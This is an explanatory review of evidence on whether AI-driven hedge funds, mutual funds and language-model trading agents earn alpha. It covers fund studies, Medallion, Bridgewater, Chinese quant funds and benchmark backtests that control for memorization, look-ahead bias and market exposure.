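According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), AI-driven funds beat other funds by about 50 basis points a month before 2017, or roughly 6% a year. In later years the difference was not statistically different from zero. This fits a steady decline in the monthly lead of about 6 basis points a year, which would erase a 50-point lead in eight or nine years. Funds usually report returns to the study's database after fees, so clients should have received most of the early advantage. An August 2025 abstract of *The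 Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* describes the early lead as risk-adjusted, so it is unlikely that the funds simply held more of the market.

The early lead also appears in figures from the data provider Eurekahedge. AI hedge funds beat the average hedge fund in every year from 2011 to 2016 except 2012 (Gravrand, 2017, *Eurekahedge*).

However, the average hedge fund was a weak benchmark in those years. According to a CFA Institute summary of hedge-fund research, an equally weighted hedge-fund index returned a total of 225% in 1997–2007 but only 25% in 2008–2016, or 2.5% a year. The share of funds with significant alpha fell from about 20% to 10%. A fund that beat the hedge-fund index by six percentage points a year would have finished only slightly ahead of the S&P 500, which returned about 7% a year over the same nine years, though the fund would probably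 have had less market exposure.

Competition from other traders using similar methods, whether or not they called themselves AI funds, seems the more likely reason the lead faded. Weaker funds that adopted AI later could have dragged down the average, but early adopters lost their advantage too. An influx of client money could also have eroded returns, as in Berk and Green's model, but AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, between 1% and 1.5% of US hedge-fund assets. Most of these funds trade liquid instruments across many markets, where $12 billion does little to exhaust an opportunity. Chen and colleagues also found no sign that investors sent money to funds merely for disclosing AI.

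AI-driven funds might earn more because skilled firms run them, rather than because they use AI. To control for this, Chen and colleagues compared AI-driven funds with "sibling" funds that the same adviser ran without AI. The AI-driven funds earned about 35 basis points a month more, or 4.2% a year. This is good evidence that the firm's quality does not explain the whole lead. It does not establish that the algorithm explains the rest, because siblings can trade different markets and a firm may assign its best people to its AI fund. The figure is also an average, so it does not show that the lead over siblings lasted beyond 2017.

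The returns of AI-driven funds also moved together less than those of other funds. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.021 between the benchmark-adjusted returns of two AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 for two non-AI funds. Benchmark-adjusted returns are the part of returns that the wider market does not explain. If the funds are equally volatile, even a very large basket of AI-driven funds is equivalent to at most 48 independent ones (1/0.021), and a basket of non-AI funds to about eight. An investor with access to many AI-driven funds could therefore diversify away far more of the risk in these returns. Low correlation does not demonstrate skill, though, since funds trading on pure noise would also be uncorrelated.

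The finding on correlations is less settled than the one on returns. The August 2025 abstract reported more comovement among AI funds than among other funds, but the 2026 version reports less. Both versions report that the AI funds' lead faded.

### Missing funds and doubtful labels

Hedge funds do not have to publish their returns. Those that report them to a commercial database mostly do so to attract clients, and this self-selection distorts any comparison that uses the data.

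Survivorship bias arises when a database or an index omits funds that have closed. Suppose ten funds start, seven earn 8%, and three lose 20% and shut down. The survivors average 8%, but all ten average −0.4%. The bias inflates the averages of both AI and human funds, and it inflates the average more for whichever group fails more often. AI-driven funds are newer on average, and new funds often close, so the bias probably inflates AI's average more. It could affect Eurekahedge's count if the company chose its list of AI funds in 2017 from those still in business.

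Self-reporting also biases the average returns in fund databases. A firm can run a fund privately for two years and then add it to a database, past returns included, only if the results are good. This raises the average, most of all for young funds. A very successful fund that wants no outside money, such as Renaissance's Medallion fund, has no reason to report, and its absence lowers the average.

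The hardest problem is identifying which funds use AI. Managers have a reason to exaggerate their use of it, and in 2024 the SEC fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about it. Other managers use machine learning heavily but don't disclose it. Both practices put some funds in the wrong group, which shrinks the measured difference. If undisclosed use grew after 2017, the AI funds' lead may have vanished partly because the comparison funds had adopted AI too, even if AI remained useful. Managers who add the AI label after a good year and drop it after a bad one have the opposite effect, making AI funds look better than they are. Chen and colleagues used year-by-year fund information, which should limit this distortion.

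Meng and Chen tested how much the labels depend on the person or program assigning them. They used a language model to judge whether advisers said they used AI in investment research or decisions, then had a second model, Qwen3-235B, apply the same rule to the same 365 text extracts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, was 0.342. The second model did not label 71 of the advisers that the first had labeled as AI users, and it added 47 others. Meng and Chen's sample consists mainly of mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, and the study by Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule, so the kappa does not apply directly to that study. The disagreement is still a reason for caution about any result that depends on a few dozen disputed labels.

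Some researchers measure a fund's use of AI by its staff instead of its marketing. *The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance*, which warns that talk of AI may be mere advertising, links employing AI specialists to 2.64% more alpha a year. Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, also found better stock picking at mutual fund firms that hired more AI staff. Hiring is harder to fake than a strategy description, but rich and successful firms can afford more specialists, and a specialist may advise a human manager without replacing one. Zhu (2026), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, suggests that a better measure would need information such as records of the tools that firms deploy and what they spend on them.

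### Mutual funds and the AIEQ record

Mutual funds must publish their returns, which removes the problem of self-reporting. It also makes the machines look less impressive.

Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found that AI-powered mutual funds did not beat the market but significantly outperformed their human-managed peers, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021). The AI funds therefore met only the easiest standard, beating the average manager. Chen and Ren attribute the funds' advantage over their peers to lower trading costs, better stock picking and fewer behavioral biases.

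*Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that funds promoting their use of AI did not perform significantly better or worse than others. The number of such funds peaked in 2023, and investors have recently been withdrawing money from them.

Older studies compare quantitative funds with discretionary ones, and many of those quantitative funds used simple rules. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Campbell Harvey and colleagues studied more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. Among equity funds, systematic and discretionary managers earned about the same risk-adjusted returns. Among macro funds, which bet on currencies, interest rates and other economy-wide prices, the systematic ones did better. The researchers had ties to Man Group, a large systematic manager, but the macro result fits the later finding that AI-driven funds are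 concentrated in macro trading.

Simona Abis's study of mutual funds, also titled *Man vs. Machine*, found that quantitative funds held more stocks than discretionary funds and focused on stock picking whatever the state of the economy. Discretionary managers shifted their attention toward market-wide conditions in recessions. A model can examine far more companies than a person can, but its designers have to anticipate which changes in the economy will matter.

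António Freitas Miguel and Yihao Chen studied whether good fund performance lasts. According to Oninvest, their sample covered the after-fee returns of 3,915 US equity funds, 217 of them quantitative, from 2000 to 2019. Among both quantitative and other funds, poor performers tended to stay poor and top performers tended to fall back. The top quantitative funds fell back more sharply, from quarter to quarter and from year to year. Differences in client flows did not explain the sharper fall, so luck, crowding into the same trades or models that had stopped working seem more likely causes.

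AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund that uses machine learning to choose American stocks, has the longest public record of any such fund that savers can buy. It launched on October 18, 2017 as the first AI-powered public fund, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, and raised more than $70 million within weeks. Nearly five years later it held only about $120 million. From its launch through 2024, the fund trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin, leaving savers with much less money than an index fund would have. Its fee of 0.75% a year explains only a small part of the gap. AIEQ can hold smaller companies than the index does, and those lagged the largest companies over the period, so some of the shortfall may come from the size of the companies it held rather than from bad forecasts. Seven years is also a short record for judging whether the fund chooses stocks well or badly.

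### Medallion

The strongest evidence that machines can earn enormous alpha is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, the firm that the mathematician Jim Simons founded. The fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's biography of Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). After fees, the fund lost money in only one of those 31 years.

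Luck cannot explain this record. Even if the after-fee returns had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points a year, which is probably too high, an average of 35 points above cash over 31 years would have a t-statistic above 6. The luckiest of 1,000 managers without alpha would typically reach about 3.

Fees account for the gap between 66% and 39%. Renaissance charged 5% of assets and, from the early 2000s, 44% of profits. The owners and employees mostly pay this fee to themselves, because Medallion stopped taking new outside money in 1993 and pushed out its remaining outside investors in the following decade. Renaissance pays out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. At that size, a 66% return is $6.6 billion a year, which would be a return of only 0.66% on $1 trillion.

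Renaissance's other funds, which do accept clients, have not matched Medallion's returns. Oninvest collected press reports of a year in which Medallion returned 30%, Renaissance Institutional Equities 22.7% and Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha 15.6%. The Institutional Equities fund then lost almost 6% in June 2025. Medallion most likely earns more because it exploits small, short-lived price patterns that cannot absorb much money.

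It is unclear whether Medallion belongs in a study of AI. Simons hired mathematicians and speech-recognition researchers, and the firm used statistical learning long before most rivals, but it keeps its current methods secret. Medallion shows that a quantitative system can earn lasting alpha at a limited size. But people built and constantly revised that system, so its record is not evidence that software can succeed without them.

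### Bridgewater's AI fund and its human-led flagship

Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge-fund firms, provides a public version of the sibling comparison. Its AIA Macro fund, led by co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen, bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Its flagship fund, Pure Alpha, relies on human researchers, although they turn many of their ideas into trading rules.

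| Fund or average | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater AIA Macro | 11% | 16.4% to September 29 |
| Bridgewater Pure Alpha | 34% | 18.4% to September |
| AQR's multistrategy fund | 19.6% | – |
| Average hedge fund (Goldman Sachs) | 11.8% | 7.0% to June |

The 2025 figures for individual funds come from a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). The 2026 figures for Bridgewater come from Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), which cites Reuters. Most of the figures came from unnamed people, and no auditor has published them. The discrepancies are small, though. A source told Sen (2025), of Reuters, that Pure Alpha gained 33% in 2025, not 34%.

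Pure Alpha, the human-led fund, earned more than AIA Macro in both years, gaining about 59% over the full 21 months compared with about 29%. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, on average, for sibling funds. But the result depends heavily on the start date. Pure Alpha had returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so it earned more in those 21 months than in the previous 13 years.

AIA Macro's record is promising but short. The fund launched in late 2023, manages more than $4.5 billion and has returned 13.2% a year, which implies a gain of about 10% from launch to the end of 2024. Cash paid roughly 4.5% a year over the period, so the fund beat cash by nearly 9% a year. If its volatility is 10%, its Sharpe ratio is about 0.9 and its t-statistic is only 1.5 after less than three years. A higher volatility would weaken the evidence, and the calculation also counts any return from ordinary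 market exposure as skill. Comparing the fund with Pure Alpha requires knowing the risk of both, since Pure Alpha may simply have made larger bets.

### What human managers earned in 2025 and 2026

AIA Macro returned 11% in 2025, close to the hedge-fund average of 11.8% reported in Goldman Sachs' *Hedge Funds Have Momentum After Posting Double-Digit Returns Last Year* (2026). The average was 11.9% in 2024. Hedge funds trailed a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds by about half a point a year in the decade through 2022, but have beaten it by nearly two points a year since then. Goldman earns fees from serving hedge funds, but these claims are modest. The average hedge fund trailed the S&P 500, which returned 17.9% in 2025, but took less stock-market risk.

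The first half of 2026 was better still, with an average gain of 7.0%, compared with a ten-year average of 4.1% for a half-year. Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026) attributes much of this gain to AI stocks. Exposure to AI produced almost 85% of alpha before fees for fundamental long/short managers, who research companies, buy the ones they like and short others. It contributed much less for quantitative funds.

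Whether this counts as alpha depends on which factors the regression includes. Suppose a manager had ten points of alpha by Goldman's measure, of which 8.5 came from AI stocks. If an analyst added a basket of AI stocks as a factor, much of the 8.5 would be counted as factor exposure, and the manager might be left with little more than 1.5 points of alpha. Some of the 8.5 would remain, because managers had moved from semiconductors in 2023–2024 to power companies and data centers, and then to makers of memory chips, and a fixed basket would have missed some of the gain from those moves. But a few well-timed moves within one theme are a small number of independent bets, so they provide little evidence about whether people can repeat them.

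The theme soon hurt their returns. In July 2026, hedge funds had their worst month relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years, according to Goldman, cited in *Sämsta månaden på 20 år för hedgefonder* (Stenlund, 2026). Fundamental long/short funds lost 2.9% in the week to October 15 but were still up 14.3% for the year, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026).

Systematic and fundamental equity portfolios both lost money in October as crowded AI positions unwound, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The data firm PivotalPath measured an average hedge-fund loss of 1.25% for the month, compared with 0.87% for the S&P 500. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds decline 1.4% in October as technology selloff hits performance* gives 1.4%. Knab (2026), in *SS&C GlobeOp*, reports a loss of 2.18% before fees among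 the administrator's client funds, though they were still up 5.73% for the year. These estimates differ by almost a percentage point for a single month, so whether an AI fund "beat the average hedge fund" can depend on which average its promoters choose.

### The rise of Chinese quantitative funds

The largest recent lead for quantitative funds was in China, where they beat discretionary funds by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). Their assets more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, about a third of the country's hedge-fund industry. Quantitative managers launched more than 6,000 products in 2025, or 46% of all new hedge funds. Ningbo Lingjun led the large quantitative firms with an average return of over 70%. The article is unsigned and names no data provider, so its exact figures are less trustworthy than those for American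 funds.

The figures are also not adjusted for risk. Many Chinese quantitative funds are "index-enhanced", meaning that they hold something close to a stock index, often one of smaller companies, and try to beat it by a few percentage points through stock selection. When small companies rally, such a fund can far outperform a cautious stock picker without forecasting anything. The proper test is how much each fund returns above the index it tracks, after fees. Also, not all quantitative funds are driven by AI, though many of these firms have invested heavily in machine learning.

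The choice of 2025 favors quantitative funds, which had heavy losses in early 2024 when the share prices of small Chinese companies collapsed. That February, the stock exchanges barred Lingjun, a quantitative manager, from trading for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute. Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some well-known discretionary managers had double-digit losses in October 2026 as AI stocks fell. Without matching figures for quantitative funds, those losses do not show that quantitative funds extended their lead.

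A real advantage is more plausible in China than in the United States, because professionals can profit from the amateurs who do much of the trading in Chinese shares. Sharpe's arithmetic limits the size of that advantage, since gains above the market must be matched by other investors' shortfalls. If quantitative funds earned 20 percentage points of alpha on 2.6 trillion yuan, other investors would have to fall short of the market by a combined 520 billion yuan every year. The funds once managed less than half as much, so the same lead then required proportionally smaller shortfalls.

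## Can language-model agents pick stocks once memory and market exposure are removed?

Language-model agents are too new to have long fund records, so most of the evidence about them comes from backtests. A conventional model can be trained on earlier data and tested on later data, but a language model released in 2026 has already been trained on years of articles about which shares rose or fell and why. A backtest on those years may therefore partly measure the model's memory.

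### An early success with headlines

The best-known early result, from Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), was very favorable. They gave ChatGPT headlines about American companies and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral. A simulated portfolio bought the stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news. If a headline came out after 4 p.m. or before 9 a.m., the portfolio traded when the market next opened and closed the position that afternoon. The test ran from October 2021 to December 2023, chosen because it came after the period covered by the model's training data.

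The GPT-4 portfolio earned an average of 38 basis points a day before trading costs, or more than 650% in total, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.28. The GPT-3.5 portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.79, and most simpler models, such as GPT-2, had negative ratios. Exposure to the market and other known factors explained little of the return.

Trading costs matter a great deal because the portfolio is rebuilt every day. If each round trip (a purchase and a sale) cost 5 basis points, the total return fell to a little over 300%, and at 10 basis points to a little over 150%. These figures fit a portfolio that pays for two round trips a day, one on the shares it buys and one on those it sells short. If so, a cost of 19 basis points per round trip would use up the entire daily return of 38 basis points. The strategy would therefore lose money if each purchase and each sale cost 10 basis points, which is modest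 for small companies, where the forecasts worked best. The short side also supplied 29 of the 38 basis points, before any fees for borrowing shares.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022 and 2.33 in 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were adopting language models and that their trades were shrinking the profit, though they call the evidence only suggestive. An annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years. That is about 2 for the first figure and about 1 for each of the others, so chance could explain much of the decline.

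In this test the model only labeled headlines, and a fixed rule did the trading. An agent also has to choose among many stocks, decide how much of each to hold and know when to sell. Tests that control for memory and market exposure have mostly found no skill in agents, although *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI agents can predict stock returns.

### Remembered markets

Lopez-Lira and Tang later examined the memory problem with Zhu in *The Memorization Problem* (2025), by asking a language model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025), the model often reproduced values almost exactly if they came from before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Telling the model to respect historical boundaries did not prevent this, and neither did masking (hiding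 names and other identifying details).

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much a model remembers about individual stocks. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how named stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero. In real forecasting a correlation of 0.05 is respectable, so an agent that used even a tenth of what the model remembers would look highly skilled.

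Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on the months after its training cutoff, but that leaves a short sample, and every new model needs a new sample. A drop in returns after the cutoff also does not prove that memory produced the earlier returns, because the market may have changed. Other researchers train models only on text from before a fixed date, or mask the data. Gao, Jiang and Yan leave the bias in and try to measure how much it affects a given forecast.

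### A headline five minutes after the close

Look-ahead bias can also enter through the news feed. Many backtests match headlines to share prices by calendar date. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4 p.m., and at 4:05 it reports profits well above expectations. The shares open at $104 the next morning and close at $103.90. A backtest that uses only the date matches the headline to the $100 close and records a purchase at that price and a sale at the next close, for a gain of 3.9%. Nobody could have made that trade on the news, because the report came out after the $100 close. An investor who read the headline and bought at the next open would have lost 0.1% by the close.

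Wang tested a rule of this kind on news from 2026. It bought a stock for one day after a headline said the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and sold short after a miss or a cut. When headlines were matched by date and trades ran from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. When headlines were released at their actual publication times and trades started at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

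The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines gained an average of 103.0 basis points when timed by calendar date but lost 8.3 when timed by publication time. If each headline led to one trade, the after-close trades gained about 18,300 basis points in total by calendar date (178 × 103.0), more than the roughly 14,200 gained by all 444 trades (444 × 32.0). The other 266 trades therefore lost about 15 basis points each, and the whole apparent profit came from trades at prices that were no longer available.

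The same error makes several kinds of news look useful. Wang sorted headlines into 22 combinations of event type and good or bad news. Five combinations had a statistically significant relation to the next day's return when the headlines were matched to returns by calendar date, but none did when they were matched by publication time. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this error by not trading on overnight news until the next open.

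To catch such leaks, Wang replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether anything the agent saw up to that day has changed. The check works only if the agent makes a decision on the chosen day. When Wang planted four kinds of leak in recorded runs, the original check missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run because it used fixed dates. After Wang moved the dates to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

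### Published agents over two decades

Even without leaks, a developer can find a flattering result by testing an agent on a few famous stocks for a few months. FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, was tested on five stocks over six months, FinAgent on six stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a longer test called FINSABER. They first repeated FinMem's trades in Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8%, but in the repeat the agent gained 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both versions still beat a buy-and-hold investor, who lost 20.5%, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the version of the model. On Amazon, the GPT-4o version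 lost 20.1%, more than the 13.3% a buy-and-hold investor lost.

Li and colleagues extended the test to 2004–2024 and chose stocks by rules an investor could have followed at the time. They drew each year's candidates from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later left the stock market. Each rule covered 63 to 91 stocks, and together the rules covered more than 100. The agents traded one stock at a time, deciding each day whether to buy, sell or hold.

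| Stocks chosen | Strategy | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| At random | FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |
| At random | FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| Recent winners | Buy and hold | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| Recent winners | FinMem | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| Recent winners | FinAgent | 14.0% | 0.10 |

Neither agent had statistically significant alpha relative to the market. The strongest result was FinAgent's alpha of 6.6% a year among recent winners, but an agent with no alpha would produce a result that extreme about a third of the time. FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was also far below that of holding the same stocks.

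In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. The agents were too cautious to benefit from those years. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, the ratio was −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. Li and colleagues attribute the agents' worse results in those years to poor control of risk. The result for falling years is based on very few years, since only 2008 clearly meets the definition and 2022 is borderline.

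FINSABER did not remove the models' memory of the test period. Li and colleagues argue that any such memory would have favored the agents, which makes the agents' failure more convincing. That is reasonable, though it assumes that an agent that remembers the past also trades on it. The larger weakness is that the test is dated, since GPT-4o is much less capable than the models of 2026 and both agents were early designs.

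JPMorgan's July 2026 backtest was less discouraging. The bank's best agent beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, but by only 0.7 percentage points a year, and the bank urged caution about the result. Even if the agent's returns typically differed from the portfolio's by just 3 points a year, it would take about 73 years for a lead of that size to reach a t-statistic of 2.

### Hiding names and dates

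Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested much newer models and tried to stop them from relying on memory. Their benchmark, KTD-FIN, uses the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in mainland China. The benchmark replaces each company's ticker, the code that identifies its shares, with an alias such as "asset_0006", and each date with a day number. The aliases change only between runs. When an agent requests data, the software converts the alias back to the ticker, looks up the figures and disguises the answer before returning it.

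To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues showed the masked data to ten leading language models and asked them to identify the stock and the date in 200 cases. No model's first guess at the stock was right more than 3.0% of the time. The best model included the right stock in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, about six times the 1.7% expected from five random guesses among 300 stocks. No model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. The masked data therefore still reveals a little about the stock's identity, but memory cannot help an agent much when it rarely identifies the stock and almost never the date.

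This seems to contradict the finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that masking fails. The results probably differ because prices are easier to disguise than words. KTD-FIN contains only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, while a news story or company report can reveal its subject through many details.

Seeing real names clearly changed how the agents traded. In one version of the test, Zhu and colleagues gave the Chinese model Step-3.5-Flash only a list of stocks, with no market data. It traded when the list showed real tickers but held cash when it showed aliases. When the model had price data and real tickers, it justified purchases by describing one company as a leading liquor maker and citing another's price jump on a particular October day, neither of which was in the data. With aliases, it cited only recent returns, volatility and rankings.

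The effect on returns was smaller. Over ten windows of about two months each, masking lowered the median return of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points and raised that of Step-3.5-Flash by 0.3 points. Memory may therefore add several points a year to some agents' measured returns, but it does not explain the very large returns in some published backtests.

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that hides the names of S&P 500 companies, their products and their executives from the language models that score each stock. Two stages of conventional machine learning then turn the scores into a portfolio of 20 stocks. The paper reports that the portfolio returned 32.2% after costs from January to the start of August 2025, compared with 8.5% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.40, against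 0.64 for the fund.

The system beat the fund in all 20 runs that Jeon and Lee made with different random starting points. But every run traded the same seven months, so they are not 20 independent tests. A Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over 145 trading days corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.1. The portfolio's drawdown was 32%, compared with 19% for the fund. When Jeon and Lee removed the language models' scores and used only ordinary price indicators, the Sharpe ratio was still 1.14, so conventional methods accounted for most of it.

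BlindTrade's advantage disappeared when Jeon and Lee added 2024, a strong year for the market, and retrained the system on earlier data. Over the longer period, its Sharpe ratio was 0.69, compared with 1.06 for the fund and 1.69 for a simple ranking of stocks by momentum minus volatility. Jeon and Lee did not run the system with real names, so the effect of hiding them is unknown.

### Ten models on the Chinese stock market

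KTD-FIN's main test covered January 2024 to April 10, 2026, or 548 trading days. Zhu and colleagues gave each of ten agents 1 million yuan and the same instructions. Each agent could use six tools to screen and compare disguised stocks, check its portfolio and test its planned trades for rule violations. Trades took place at the next day's opening price and cost 5 basis points for purchases and 15 for sales. The table gives each model's median result over several runs.

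| Agent's model | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Turnover per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 1.13 | 24.5% | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 0.98 | 24.6% | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 1.15 | 15.6% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.98 | 26.7% | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 0.89 | 29.4% | 44 |
| *CSI 300 index* | 36.9% | – | – | 0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 0.49 | 29.0% | 25 |
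| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 0.29 | 49.7% | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 0.19 | 42.4% | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 | 44.9% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | 45.5% | 85 |

Half of the agents beat the index, and the best beat it by 48 percentage points. The four with the lowest returns traded the most. Turnover here counts both purchases and sales, so a turnover of 100 means buying about 50 times the portfolio's value each year and selling the same amount. At the benchmark's rates, that trading costs 50 × 0.05% + 50 × 0.15% = 10% of the portfolio's value a year.

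Zhu and colleagues then asked where the returns came from. For each day they fitted the returns of all the stocks to nine traits, including momentum, volatility and how easily the shares trade:

r = c + Σxλ + ε

Here r is one stock's return on that day, and c is the return common to all stocks. Each x is how strongly the stock has a trait, and λ is the return that day from having that trait. The remainder, ε, is specific to the stock. An agent's selection alpha is the daily average of ε across its holdings, weighted by position size and summed over the test. It measures whether the agent's stocks did better than other stocks with the same traits.

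| Agent's model | Common return | Style exposure | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +42.5% | +15.5% | −4.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +29.6% | +26.4% | −7.4% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +29.5% | +17.5% | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +38.3% | +23.6% | −38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +38.5% | +23.1% | −43.0% |
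| GLM-5.1 | +39.5% | +27.5% | −61.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% |

These figures are averages across each model's runs, while the returns above are medians, so the figures don't sum to those returns. Every agent earned a good return from the rising market and from the traits of the stocks it held, but none earned a meaningful amount from choosing among similar stocks. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest total return but only the sixth-highest selection alpha.

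Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for selection alpha, so Claude's +0.2% is best read as zero. The nine traits all come from prices and trading volumes and don't include a company's industry or how cheap its shares are. Gains from a lucky bet on an industry, or losses from a bad one, could therefore be counted as stock selection. Still, losses of 40 to 80 points are much worse than one would expect from random choices. The four worst agents had similar style exposures to the others and lost by picking the wrong stocks within those styles.

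Conventional models did better than the language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 of them on data up to 2022, validated them on 2023 data and traded them under the same market rules as the agents. Fourteen beat the index, compared with five of the ten agents. The median conventional model returned 55%, and the median agent returned 39%. A neural network called SFM had the highest return, at 86.6%. This was only slightly higher than Qwen's return, but SFM had a drawdown of 7.4% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.02. Twelve of the 18 conventional models had higher Sharpe ratios than any language-model agent.

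The conventional models tended to hold less volatile stocks that had risen steadily, while the agents bought volatile ones that had just moved sharply. Zhu and colleagues did not publish selection alpha for the conventional models, so their lead may also come from exposure to a style that did well in that period. The contest also favored the conventional models, which are built to rank stocks from a table of prices. It included no news, company accounts or other text, so the agents could not use the ability to read, which is the main thing a language model adds.

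### Ninety-one runs in three American markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, includes news. Its agents traded 56 large American stocks in 2020, in 2022 and from January 2 to November 11, 2026. These periods cover a crash and rebound, a long decline and a rising market. After every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, technical indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock. It could hold at most ten stocks and could not sell short. Trades took place at the next open, with realistic costs.

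Wang tested six models from four companies on data with real names and on data with names, dates and price levels disguised. The table shows average returns in the disguised runs.

| Agent's model or strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
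| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| *S&P 500 fund* | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| *All 56 stocks, equally weighted* | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| *Trend-following rule* | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Every model beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, but this doesn't necessarily show skill, because the agents had only 44% of their money in shares on an average day that year and earned interest on the rest as cash. They also timed the 2020 crash badly, holding an average of 69% in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after much of the rebound.

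The 56 companies were hand-picked from among today's largest, so they include many of the winners since 2020. As the table shows, holding all of them in equal amounts would have beaten the S&P 500 fund by 23 percentage points that year. The favorable list also inflates the trend-following rule's 67.4%, but it makes the agents' results look worse, since they were choosing from the same stocks.

Wang adjusted the returns for exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 alphas (the returns left after this adjustment) was statistically significant, and the largest t-statistic in absolute value was 1.79. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points with only one year of returns. An agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year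 to be statistically significant.

The average over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. That interval may be too narrow, since it treats different models in the same market as independent even though they may have made similar bets. Even so, it makes it unlikely that these models had a useful amount of alpha on average.

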